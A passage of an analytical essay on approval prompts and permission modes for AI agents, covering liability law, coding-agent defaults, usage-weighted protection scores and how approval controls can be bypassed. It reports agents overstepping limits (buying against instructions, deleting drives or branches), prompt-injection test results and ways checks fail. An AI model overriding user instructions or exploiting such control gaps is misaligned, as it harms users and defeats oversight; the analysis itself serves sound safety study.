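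Meta went further after acquiring Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* reports that the new terms make users solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do. Agents on Moltbook can post without a person approving each message, so users may be held responsible for text they have never read.

European consumers have long had rights that a company's terms can't remove. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2024) for the European Economic Area and Switzerland, which have since been replaced, capped liability at €100 or six months' fees. But the cap didn't apply to fraud, to death or injury caused by negligence, or to anything else that the law forbids a company to limit, including the right to a service of satisfactory quality.

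### Warnings

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the support page for AI agents in Windows, warns that models may hallucinate and that a prompt injection could lead an agent to leak data or install malware. Microsoft recommends that people understand the security implications before turning the feature on.

The objection is that few home users can judge that risk. Someone who enables the feature after reading the page has formally accepted a danger they couldn't estimate, and if something goes wrong, Microsoft can say it warned them. The trade press was critical for a different reason. HotHardware's *Microsoft Warns Windows 11 AI Agents May Hallucinate Or Even Install Malware* argues that if agents become part of Windows before developers fix these failures, any hallucination could destroy someone's data. It cites one user's report that Google's coding tool Antigravity had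 deleted an entire drive. That is an argument against shipping the feature early, but it doesn't show that Microsoft wrote the warning to avoid liability.

The warning was better than saying nothing, because the feature was an experimental preview and off by default, so people could still decline when the warning reached them. Microsoft also gave agents their own accounts, separate from the user's, and changed their access to personal files. At first, turning the feature on gave agents access to six folders, including Documents and Pictures. In a later preview build, Windows prompted the user for consent by default when an agent tried to access files in those folders. Unlike the warning, this change helps people who never read the support page.

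A simpler flaw in the warning is that one person accepts the risk for everyone who uses the computer. Only an administrator can turn the feature on, but it is then on for all users. A parent who turns it on also accepts the risk for a teenager whose schoolwork is on the same machine.

### Approval records

Microsoft's stated goals include having users approve the actions agents take and keeping a log that distinguishes the agent's actions from the user's and reveals tampering. Such a log can support the user if it shows that the agent deleted a folder without asking, or the company if it shows that the user approved the deletion. Media Drum World warns Muse's British customers that tapping yes on a wrong order may make it harder to argue that the mistake wasn't theirs.

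Even accurate records may not settle a dispute. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a person who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The shop has a record of an order from the person's account, the agent provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction.

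The gap comes from the way agents log in. The user may have connected the agent to the shop weeks earlier, which gave the agent an access token that the shop accepts as proof of permission. The token still works at checkout. Only the agent's provider knows about the ban on buying, so the shop sees a valid customer and takes the order.

Luitel proposes that the agent carry the user's instruction to the companies it deals with. The provider would translate the request into a rule that other systems can check, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", and the user would approve that version. The provider would then sign the rule digitally, and each company involved would record the same reference number for the task. If the agent tried to buy something anyway, the shop would check the rule at checkout and refuse the order, so the record would prevent the attempted purchase as well as document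 it.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) creates records that can show the limits a user approved and the information each participant saw. But AP2 doesn't set rules for who bears a loss, how long companies must keep the records or how a user can obtain them. A buyer with perfect AP2 records could prove what they had authorised and still need a contract term, card rule or statute that requires someone to repay them.

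Better records can also hurt users. Suppose the provider mistranslates the shirt request as "buy one shirt, maximum $30" and the user approves it without noticing the error. The signed record now contradicts what the user originally asked for. Luitel would therefore have the provider keep the original wording too, so that an investigator could compare the two.

Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, are more pessimistic about whether responsibility can be assigned at all. They argue that human and machine contributions often become too entangled to separate, which undermines liability rules that depend on separating them. This argument is more convincing for a jointly written essay than for a purchase, because a good log can record who proposed an order and who approved it.

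In the US, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) on July 21, 2026. It would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions, and it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user had delegated authority to an agent. According to Luitel, it wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across companies, which is what the shirt dispute lacks. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. NIST is separately working on the identity and permissions of agents, but its initial effort covers agents that operate inside organisations, not consumer agents that deal with outside shops.

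### Moral crumple zones

Blame can also move to users without a contract or a lawsuit. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and in Elish's analogy the human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

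An approval prompt can put a user in much the same position. The agent chooses the command, and the developer decides when a prompt appears and what it displays. The user then has a few seconds to approve or reject the command. Yet the user's click is the easiest of these decisions to find in a log and explain to a manager.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how limiting overseers' choices affects how responsible they feel. The study analysed responses from 274 people, each of whom supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather. In each round, participants watched a video of the flight until an alarm sounded, and ten seconds later six possible actions appeared on the screen. They had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or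 one available, depending on the group. In the last round, every action led to a crash, so that all participants had experienced a failure before they rated how responsible they felt.

Participants with one available action felt less responsible than everyone else, and felt that they had understood less and had less influence on the outcome. People with two, four and six choices showed no detectable difference, which suggests that having some choice mattered more than having many. The group with one action also made the best decisions over the first nine rounds, which is unsurprising because the system had left them only the correct action.

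Ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't differ detectably between the groups. The paper's abstract describes no change in ratings of the AI system's responsibility, but its results section reports a significant difference between people with one action and people with six.

One action plus the option to reject it closely resembles an approval prompt. If the finding carries over, users feel least responsible with approval prompts, even though companies' terms make them responsible for everything. That would give them little reason to read the prompts carefully. But participants couldn't save the drone by rejecting every action, whereas refusing a command usually leaves things as they were. A prompt therefore offers a more meaningful choice than the experiment did, and its users may feel more responsible. The participants were also novices with nothing at stake.

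The experiment measured how responsible people felt, while Elish's argument is about how much others blame them. Faas and colleagues warn that overseers without a meaningful choice risk becoming scapegoats, but testing that directly would require asking outsiders to assign blame for the same failure with and without an approval click.

### Product liability

European law will soon restrict liability shifting much more than contract terms suggest. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they weren't negligent. It covers products that reach the market after December 8, 2026, and it counts software as a product. Software in the cloud counts too, and courts should treat AI developers as manufacturers, according to the preamble to the European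 Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the text that legislators prepared for signature.

An agent already on sale can come under the new rules if an update substantially modifies it, because the law treats the modified version as newly marketed. Routine bug fixes wouldn't qualify, but an update that gave a chat assistant control of a user's files might.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design, its instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use. According to the preamble, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A contract also can't limit or exclude the manufacturer's liability to the injured person, so a $100 cap wouldn't affect a claim under the directive.

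A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the user's own fault contributed to the damage. A developer would presumably argue that clicking to approve a destructive command was such a fault.

Users have a good reply, because the preamble counts some misuse as foreseeable and gives the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. A developer that has published a 13.6% catch rate for its testers would struggle to argue that inattentive approval was unforeseeable. This helps the user show the product was defective, but a court could still find the user careless and divide the loss. If recovering deleted photos cost €2,000 and the court put a quarter of the fault on the user, the developer would pay €1,500. No court has yet applied these rules to an approval prompt.

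If a prompt injection leads a defective agent to wipe the user's photos, the directive doesn't let the developer reduce its liability by blaming the outside attacker, but the developer can still blame a user who approved the command. Approval prompts may therefore be especially valuable to a developer in cases of prompt injection, where the user is the only other party whose conduct can reduce the developer's liability.

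Claimants must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult when the evidence is on the developer's servers. But once a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Developers can try to rebut these presumptions and can ask for relevant evidence that the claimant holds.

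The biggest limitation is the kind of loss. These examples assume that the claimant could prove a defect:

| What the agent does | Can the user claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Deletes family photos that have no backup | Yes, for the destruction of private data |
| Deletes family photos that the user can restore for free | Probably not, because there may be no material loss |
| Deletes unfinished code from an employer's server | No, because the data has a professional use |
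| Ruins a home heating system with bad commands | Yes, for damage to property |
| Sends the user's passwords to a stranger | Not for the leak alone, though data protection law may help |
| Buys an unwanted shirt | No, because the loss is purely financial |

The directive excludes even data used for both private and professional purposes, so it will be of little help at work to software developers, who took part in many of the studies of approval prompts. They would have to rely on contracts, negligence law or other national laws, which the directive leaves in place.

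American law has a similar principle for warnings. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary that many US courts follow, a manufacturer generally can't rely on a warning that leaves much of a danger in place if it could reasonably have designed the danger out. A lawyer might argue that a developer could have held deleted files in a temporary area, as the file system YoloFS does, instead of relying on a prompt. The outcome would be uncertain because US courts disagree about when software counts as a product, and most states restrict product liability claims for purely financial losses.

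### Consumer and payment law

British consumer law focuses on how businesses treat their customers. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says businesses are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company built it. Businesses that break consumer law can be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The guidance mainly covers agents that deal with a firm's customers, such as one that processes refunds. As Media Drum World notes, it doesn't directly settle what happens when a person's own assistant misreads their instructions.

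The company behind a personal assistant is itself a business with customers. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) considers an agent that negotiates offers, switches providers and buys things for a consumer. According to the law firm Ashurst, the safeguards that the CMA identifies for such an agent include accepting liability for its actions and requiring confirmation. The CMA lists the two together, so a company can't assume that asking for confirmation frees it from accepting liability.

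British consumer contracts for services automatically require the company to use reasonable skill and care, and a disclaimer can't remove that requirement. But it covers how the company acts and doesn't guarantee a good result. Meta could argue that it had tested Muse properly and that the occasional wrong order is unavoidable. According to El Balad, no court has tested how the requirement applies to harm caused by AI agents. The Law Commission has proposed that product liability should cover software, including AI systems. Developers could then be liable for some kinds of damage even if they had taken care.

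UK regulators have also commented on the quality of approvals. Mondaq's *The DRCF's Quiet Warning To Businesses On Agentic AI* summarises a paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of four regulators. The paper isn't official policy, but Mondaq's article takes it to mean that human involvement in significant decisions must be more than rubber-stamping. Malcolm (2026), an executive at the UK's data protection regulator, writes in the blog post *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* that transparency suffers if people don't learn the risks of the actions they authorise.

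A user who disputes a payment made by an agent will often go to their bank first. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. If the customer denies consenting, the bank has to produce evidence, and a record that someone used the customer's card or login isn't necessarily enough. This helps a user whose agent paid with stored details without asking. If the user clicked to approve the payment, the bank has evidence of consent that it would otherwise lack.

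US rules give less protection to someone who has lent out their card. A consumer who gives another person a debit card and permission to use it generally bears the loss if that person goes beyond the permission, unless the consumer has already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The rule was written for relatives and colleagues, and it isn't clear how it applies to software. For credit cards, the law limits the holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But the limit doesn't apply if the holder's conduct reasonably led others to believe that the spender had permission, and a shop might argue that connecting an agent did so.

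The Financial Conduct Authority has asked regulated firms to consider whether they should accept payments instructed by agents, and what liabilities would follow, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*.

Another option is to limit what the agent can spend. In a trial under the authority's supervision, an agent bought nine small pizzas using a mandate agreed with Lloyds Bank. The mandate set a maximum for each payment and each month, and the agent never received the account's security details. Muse pays with the customer's card, which has no such built-in limit for the agent. A spending limit caps the loss even if the user approves every payment without looking, though the agent could still buy the wrong thing.

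### The shirt, with and without a click

Instructions to search but not buy are probably common. In one survey cited by Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices and only 11% trusted it to place an order. Suppose that an agent buys the $30 shirt despite such an instruction. The user's position depends heavily on what happened just before the order:

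| Before the order | What the records show | User's position |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | An instruction not to buy, followed by a purchase | Strongest: the user never agreed to this payment |
| A prompt that asks only "Allow this action?" | A yes, but no item, price or mention of buying | Arguable: the user didn't know what they were approving |
| A prompt that shows the shop, the shirt, the price and a "Buy" button | A specific yes, given after the instruction not to buy | Weak: the user appears to have changed their mind |

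If the agent showed no prompt, a British buyer can tell the bank that they didn't consent to the payment. The bank may answer that the buyer gave the agent their card, and the outcome is uncertain because there is little precedent. An American buyer has a harder case, since connecting a card to an agent resembles lending it to someone. The $50 limit for credit cards wouldn't help much, because the shirt costs less. The buyer would depend on the card company's own policy, which is often more generous than the law.

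The buyer could also complain to the agent's provider. The $250 cap in Muse's US terms would easily cover the shirt, but the terms exclude mistaken and unauthorised actions. Anthropic's terms make the buyer responsible for "all Actions", including this purchase. In the UK, by contrast, if an agent buys something after being explicitly told not to, that is decent evidence that the provider didn't use reasonable skill and care.

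A clear prompt changes nearly all of this. The user told the agent not to buy, but asking "Do you want this one?" is a reasonable way to end a search, and a yes is a new instruction. The bank has proof of consent, and the provider can argue that the user's decision caused the purchase. It would be a stretch to call this objectionable liability shifting, because the user made an informed choice.

A user who approved the vague prompt, "Allow this action?", might have thought it meant opening a web page or saving the shirt to a list. A log that records only "approved" would look the same as one from the clear prompt, so a fair adjudicator would want to see the screen as the user saw it. If the provider hasn't kept a record of that screen, the approval is weak evidence of what the user agreed to.

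The quickest remedy for an unwanted shirt is to return it. British shoppers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, whether or not they clicked to approve them. In the US, keeping the shirt would weaken a claim that the payment was unauthorised, because a payment generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the cardholder benefited from it. Returns don't help with a $40,000 transfer, one of Luitel's larger examples, so who loses the money could depend on whether the user clicked to approve it.

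### Who can avoid the loss most cheaply

Defenders of prompts can reply that users should bear some of these losses. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Only the user knows whether they wanted a shirt, and checking a confirmation screen takes seconds. If companies had to refund every order that a customer confirmed and regretted, they would raise prices even for careful customers, and everyone would have less reason to check the screen.

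This is a good argument for purchases, but it is much weaker for coding agents. The difference is largely due to how many prompts a person has to read for each bad action they catch. If t is the time it takes to read a prompt, and d and c are again the share of dangerous requests and the catch rate, then

reading time per dangerous action caught = t / (d × c)

Suppose that one order in 20 is wrong, that checking an order takes ten seconds and that buyers catch 90% of the errors. They would spend less than four minutes checking for each error they caught. Now suppose that one coding prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. With the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study, users took 33 seconds and caught 76% of violations. At those rates, a user would have to read for about 12 hours to catch each dangerous command, which comes to roughly $365 at $30 an hour. This is probably an underestimate, because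 people would presumably be less careful when violations are this rare.

A destructive command can easily do more than $365 of damage, so careful reading may still be worthwhile. Even then, the user may not be the one who can prevent the loss at the lowest cost. A developer who changes a default, adds a sandbox or makes deletions reversible protects every user with a single change. The developer also sees failures across many sessions, while most users see only their own.

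The reply also assumes that users can apply what they know about their own intentions, which they can do only if the prompt shows what the action will do. A buyer who sees a shirt and a price can compare them with what they wanted, but a programmer who sees a request to run a setup script can't tell whether the script does what they want. In Hossain and colleagues' invoice example, the system, not the user, had the information needed to prevent the loss.

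Standing grants further weaken the case for blaming the user. A user who clicked "don't ask again" last month approved a type of action without seeing the command that later caused the damage. They may deserve some blame for a reckless grant, such as allowing every command on a machine with valuable data, but they are much harder to blame if the product described the grant as a convenience and didn't explain how much it covered.

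An approval should therefore count against a user roughly to the extent that the prompt revealed the consequence and the user could realistically refuse. The European rule on shared fault allows this, since courts can reduce compensation partially instead of awarding all or nothing. The rule also gives developers a reason to keep the exact text of each prompt along with the user's answer. Either side could then use that record to prove whether the prompt made clear what the user was approving or asked only a vague question.

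## Restrictive options and permissive defaults

A product's settings determine whether a user sees an approval prompt. A rater can assess the strictest mode a product offers, its default mode, or the settings people end up using, and the results can differ greatly. The strictest mode matters to a careful buyer who intends to use it. The default mode applies to people who never change the settings. But the harm a product prevents across all its users depends on the settings they use.

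Claude Code had a strict default, but many users bypassed it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, published in March 2026, called the default at the time "purposefully conservative" because the agent asked before every file write and shell command. By June, a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Users can enter this mode by launching the program with the option `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which Anthropic advises against using outside isolated environments.

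### Starting modes in five coding agents

Developers have chosen different defaults. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has had automated review as its recommended default since May 29, 2026, according to its manual, *Run Modes*. The Copilot agent in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, starts with manual permissions, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*. Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, asks before using most tools that write, as Google's *Policy engine* describes. In Codex, the user answers approval requests by default, according to OpenAI.

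| Agent | Starting mode | A stricter option | Loosest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | An automated reviewer checks most actions other than reading files and editing the project | Manual mode | Bypass mode |
| Codex | Works freely inside a sandbox and asks the user before going beyond it | Read-only sandbox | Full access, with no sandbox and no prompts |
| Cursor | Runs commands in a sandbox where it can and sends most others to an automated reviewer | Allowlist mode with an empty list | Run Everything |
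| Copilot in VS Code | Runs common read-only commands and asks the user about riskier ones | Extra rules that require approval | Allow all |
| Gemini CLI | Asks before most tools that write | Read-only plan mode | "Yolo" mode, slang for approving everything |

All five would get a "yes" for approval prompts, but a new user of Claude Code or Cursor will see far fewer of them than a new user of Copilot. Cursor has also stopped offering new users its "Ask Every Time" mode. They can get the same behaviour by choosing Allowlist mode and leaving the list empty, though few are likely to think of that.

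The default can also vary within a product. In VS Code, a session that works in a separate worktree, a second copy of the project's files, always uses "Allow all". The worktree protects the main copy from unwanted edits, but it is only a folder, so without a sandbox the agent could delete files elsewhere on the machine without a prompt. Cursor's cloud agents never ask for approval because each has its own machine, which protects the user's laptop but not a company database for which the agent has a password. Claude Code still starts in the stricter Manual mode in organisations that have applied its configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

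Sandboxes also differ in their default network access. Codex blocks it by default, according to OpenAI, while the Copilot sandbox allows outgoing connections unless someone restricts them, according to Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code*. Cursor blocks the network except for a long list of sites that developers often need, including GitHub and Google's cloud services. An attacker could have an account on either of those, so a stolen password might still get out. A checklist that records only whether an agent has a sandbox would not show these differences.

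Willison argued in March that coding agents should run by default in a sandbox with fixed limits on files and connections, because an AI reviewer gives no guarantee. For example, Anthropic's reviewer let agents install a project's listed software packages, which would not protect against a package an attacker had tampered with. However, a sandbox can't block unwanted changes inside the area it permits without also blocking wanted ones. The two protections work well together, and Cursor uses both by default.

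An approval prompt can also change the mode. In *Run mode not respected*, a post on Cursor's user forum, Paul_Boudreaux complained that a request to run a single command came with a box labelled "Enable Auto-review" already ticked. Clicking "Run" without unticking it switched Cursor from the user's chosen Allowlist mode to automated review. Cursor replied that the box was an intentional nudge towards a newer mode and conceded that it wasn't clear enough about consent. Automated review may well be safer than a long allowlist, but a log of that click would show that the user approved a command and changed a security setting, when they probably meant only to approve the command.

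### How a strict mode loosens over time

A strict mode can become permissive without anyone changing the mode, because each prompt that offers "don't ask again" lets users turn off future prompts. They can usually revoke that permission, but they have to find the right menu, and nothing during a task gives them a reason to look for it.

Suppose a user chooses the standing option on one prompt in 20 and otherwise approves a single use. The chance that a given type of command still triggers a prompt after n prompts of that type is 0.95ⁿ, which is about half after 14 prompts and 8% after 50. The most common types of command therefore stop triggering prompts first. In coding, these include commands that run general-purpose tools such as Python, which can do some of the worst damage.

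This happens even among people who should know the risks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". In Codex, such a rule removes both the approval prompt and the sandbox for those commands. One person had permanently allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its checks turned off.

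How much a single approval permits varies by product. In VS Code, a user can approve one exact command or a suggested prefix, such as `npm run build`, for a single session or permanently. Approving a website covers only the exact host shown. Approvals are broader in Android Studio, Google's tool for building phone apps, where granting a high-level permission such as writing files authorises all the related tools, according to Google's *Manage agent permissions*. In Snowflake's coding agent, CoCo, approving a tool once typically allows it for the rest of the chat. Snowflake's *Permission modes* warns that switching the approval mode in one chat changes it for every project on the machine.

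Even a narrow grant can be broader than it appears. If the agent can edit the project's settings file, it can change what `npm run build` does after the user has approved that command.

People are selective about standing grants, but not reliably so. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 203 people in the US to decide what an imagined assistant could share with outside tools. Of these participants, 82.8% chose "always share" at least once. They chose it for 56% of requests about entertainment but only 22% of those about finance, which suggests some care. But when they wrongly believed that a task needed the requested data, they allowed sharing in 78% of cases, and 30% of their answers were standing grants. The scenarios were hypothetical and concerned data, so the rates for shell commands could be quite different.

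### The June 2026 figures for Claude Code

Anthropic published unusually detailed figures on the settings of its users as of June 2026:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Active command-line users who had written a rule allowing shell commands | 49.5% |
| Users who had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | 25% |

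These shares have different bases and can't be added together. The 62% includes anyone who had ever clicked "don't ask again", even for something as mild as running a project's tests, so it overstates how many people had little protection. The 25% is a share of sessions, so people who start many sessions count for more.

The breadth of the rules is more worrying than their number. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed every command for a language such as Python, which it considers practically the same. Its wording leaves unclear whether these are shares of all active command-line users or only of those who had written rules. In the first case, almost everyone who had written a rule had written one that allowed nearly any command. Even in the second, Manual mode offered little protection against dangerous shell commands for about 24% of users (0.48 × 49.5%).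 Anthropic adds that the share was growing by about a percentage point a week.

Running an agent in bypass mode in a disposable container that holds no passwords may be safer than running it with approval prompts on a laptop. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the bypass sessions ran in isolation. If most did, the 25% figure would be much less alarming.

### A score weighted by use

A score can take account of all this by weighting the protection of each mode by how often people use it:

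use-weighted protection = sum over all modes of (share of use × protection)

Protection is again the share of dangerous actions that the controls stop. Here is the calculation for an invented product:

| Mode | Share of sessions | Protection | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10% | 80% | 8.0 points |
| Default | 65% | 10% | 6.5 points |
| Bypass | 25% | 0% | 0 points |
| All sessions | 100% | | 14.5% |

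The product would get full credit on a checklist item for offering a strict mode, although it stops only about one dangerous action in seven.

Making the strict mode perfect would add only 2 points to the sum, because so few people use it. Moving every bypass user back to the default would add 2.5. Raising the default's protection from 10% to 50% would add 26, so a developer who wants to prevent harm should usually start with the default.

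Weighting by sessions is convenient, but weighting by the number of dangerous actions in each mode would be more accurate, since an agent that never stops to ask can do more in a session. If bypass sessions contained three times as many dangerous actions as the others, the score would fall to 9.7% (14.5 ÷ 1.5). If most bypass sessions ran in disposable containers, it would rise. The 0% for bypass mode is also a simplification, because it counts only the permission system and ignores dangerous actions that the model declines to take.

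A developer's score depends partly on its users' choices, which the developer might object to. But the developer decides how often prompts interrupt people, how much each standing grant covers and how easy it is to turn the checks off. In the ChatGPT desktop app, for instance, full access doesn't appear in the permissions menu until the user enables it in the settings, according to OpenAI's guide to permissions. Users can still choose full access but are less likely to switch to it by accident.

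The objection is stronger when the buyer can lock the settings. Since June 2026, administrators have been able to stop developers from using bypass mode in Copilot, as GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) explains. OpenAI permits its own staff to use only sandboxed modes of Codex and uses the automated reviewer. A company that locked everyone into the invented product's strict mode would get close to 80% protection if it also restricted standing grants and its staff didn't turn to another tool. That company should give the strictest option full credit, but a rater who wants to know how the public fares should give it very little.

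### When users write the rules in advance

If frequent prompts drive people towards bypass mode, letting them set sensible rules before the agent starts might help. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who supervised the simulated day, with its seven overreaching actions. Thirty-five wrote rules first, 34 decided on every action, and 44 left some decisions to a model.

Each of the 35 people wrote one rule for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and opening private information. They could choose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never". No option was preselected. Five harmless actions that fell outside these categories ran without a prompt.

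The people with rules blocked the least overreach, 39.6%, compared with 59.6% for those who decided on every action and 53.9% for those who had the model's help. After statistical adjustment, they trailed those who decided on every action by 20.1 percentage points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They trailed those who had the model's help by an adjusted 14.5 points, but this gap was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

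The rules themselves did little harm, because most of them decided nothing. Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "do it automatically" for 10. Multiplying the 35 participants by the seven overreaching actions gives 245 cases:

| Rule that applied | Cases of overreach | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask me first | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Do it automatically | 15 | 15 | 0 |
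| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

So users had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran.

The "never" option went mostly unused, a smaller case of what happened with the strict mode. Every action that opened private information was overreach, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked nothing that the task required. Only 10 of the 35 chose it. If all of them had, and nothing else had changed, the group would have blocked 54.3% of the overreach. But they couldn't have known when they wrote the rule that it would block only overreach, and wanting to decide case by case was reasonable. In other categories, "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the task needed.

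People with rules approved 66.8% of the overreach the agent asked them about, while people who decided on everything approved 40.3%. This difference is harder to explain. Part of it is selection, since the most cautious participants had chosen "never" and so got no prompt. But selection can't explain all of it, because even when automatic outcomes are counted, the agent read private messages for 19 of the 35 people with rules (54%) and 12 of the 34 who decided on every action (35%).

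Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, though the study can't test that. Feeling in control was a poor guide to protection, since participants reported similarly high control under all three designs. Their stated preferences were also a poor guide. Before the simulation, participants said which actions the assistant should never take, yet they approved 24 of the 56 prompts they later received about those actions.

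Nineteen of the 35 people with rules joined after the random assignment ended, when Yan recruited more participants for that group alone. This doesn't seem to explain the result, because the gap with the first group was even larger, at 25 points, among the participants from the original random assignment. The bigger limitation is that the four categories were very coarse. A rule such as "pay up to $40 for things I asked for" might have settled more cases in advance. The participants also had no money or data of their own at risk.

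### Fewer prompts with more protection

Since Claude Code's move to automated review, users in auto mode see fewer prompts, but more of the dangerous commands get checked. This is the strongest counterexample to the idea, which Yan's study might suggest, that a product that asks less often protects people less, partly because of how Claude Code treats standing grants. When a user enters auto mode, the program suspends any rule broad enough to permit almost any command, such as one that allows everything in Python, and restores it when the user leaves. A Python script that deleted a customer database could run unchecked under that rule in Manual mode, but the reviewer in auto mode would examine it first.

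Automated review may also discourage people from using bypass mode. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because prompts were pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks entirely. Since mid-May, about 10% of Gusto's sessions have included at least one blocked action, though some of those blocks were presumably mistakes.

In an example based on OpenAI's own use of Codex, Trębacz and colleagues describe 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have produced a prompt under manual approval. OpenAI's reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and only three cases reached a person. A user who gets three prompts instead of 720 has a much better reason to read them. The example doesn't establish that the reviewer refused the right seven actions,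 but in a separate test it refused 90.3% of synthetic actions in which an agent had been overeager, for example by weakening a security setting.

Anthropic's best evidence from real use comes from comparing flagged sessions. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, and the gap held at every level of severity that Anthropic tested. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

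Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so a lower percentage doesn't necessarily mean a safer mode. Suppose that each mode had 10 seriously harmful sessions in every 10,000, and that the systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto sessions, including all the harmful ones. The harm rates among flagged sessions would be about 6.3% and 2.4%, matching Anthropic's figures, even though the two modes were equally safe. Auto sessions might well attract more flags for harmless reasons, for instance because they contain more actions or because a blocked attempt looks suspicious. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to report how many sessions each mode had and how many it flagged.

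Users also chose their own modes, which could bias the comparison in either direction. Auto mode would look better than it is if users kept manual approval for risky work, and worse if they used auto mode for long, unattended tasks. Sessions in Manual mode can also include commands that a standing grant allowed without a prompt. Some of the harm in those sessions may have come from such commands, and that harm would be evidence against broad grants more than against human judgement.

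Anthropic could settle most of this by randomly assigning new users to a starting mode and counting serious harm across all their sessions. An easier test would use the staggered launch. Individual and Team plans got the new default in August, before Enterprise customers, so Anthropic could compare how the rate of harm changed in each group over those weeks.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, using the same attacks in each mode. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, and the average success rate in bypass mode was 0.09%. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, 5.83% of the attacks succeeded with automated review and 19.03% with full access. Claude Code without a reviewer did better than Codex with one, so the model mattered more than the permission mode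 in this test.

The exact figures should be treated with some caution because Anthropic paid for the test and OpenAI updated its reviewer shortly before the results came out. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection, which left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions. A model that resists prompt injection can still misunderstand its user, which is how the branch deletion happened.

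Changing a default mainly affects people who never chose a setting. Users who had made bypass mode their default keep it, although on most plans Claude Code shows them a one-time prompt to switch to auto mode. Many sessions may therefore still start in bypass mode, as they did in June. If the invented product raised its default's protection from 10% to 80% but a quarter of sessions stayed in bypass mode, its use-weighted score would be 60%.

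## Controls that are documented but do not take effect

A strict mode protects people only if it works as documented. Agents and attackers have bypassed approval controls in real products, and a careless setup can let actions bypass them by accident. A control can fail in four ways: the action may never reach it, the approval may cover something broader or different from what runs, a refusal may not stop the action, or the named reviewer may be in no position to refuse. An auditor can check for each failure, mostly with harmless test actions.

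### Actions that never reach the control

A coding agent can usually make changes in several ways: shell commands, file-editing tools, a browser, connected apps and helper agents that it starts itself. The developer may have required approval for only some of these. Whether approval is required can also depend on the type of session. In VS Code, for example, sessions in a separate worktree run without prompts.

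To check this, an auditor can list the routes, send harmless stand-ins for dangerous actions (such as deleting a marked test file) through each one, and count how many reach a reviewer. The count should be separate for each route. Suppose the auditor tries 40 actions on each of five routes and 190 of the 200 reach the reviewer. Overall coverage is 95%, but if all ten misses involved connected apps, a quarter of the test actions on that route ran without review.

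The auditor also needs a record that doesn't come from the agent, such as the operating system's log. A deletion in that log without a matching review is a miss. Users can rarely make this comparison themselves. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said "you can't really perceive" what helper agents are doing.

### Approvals that cover more than the user meant

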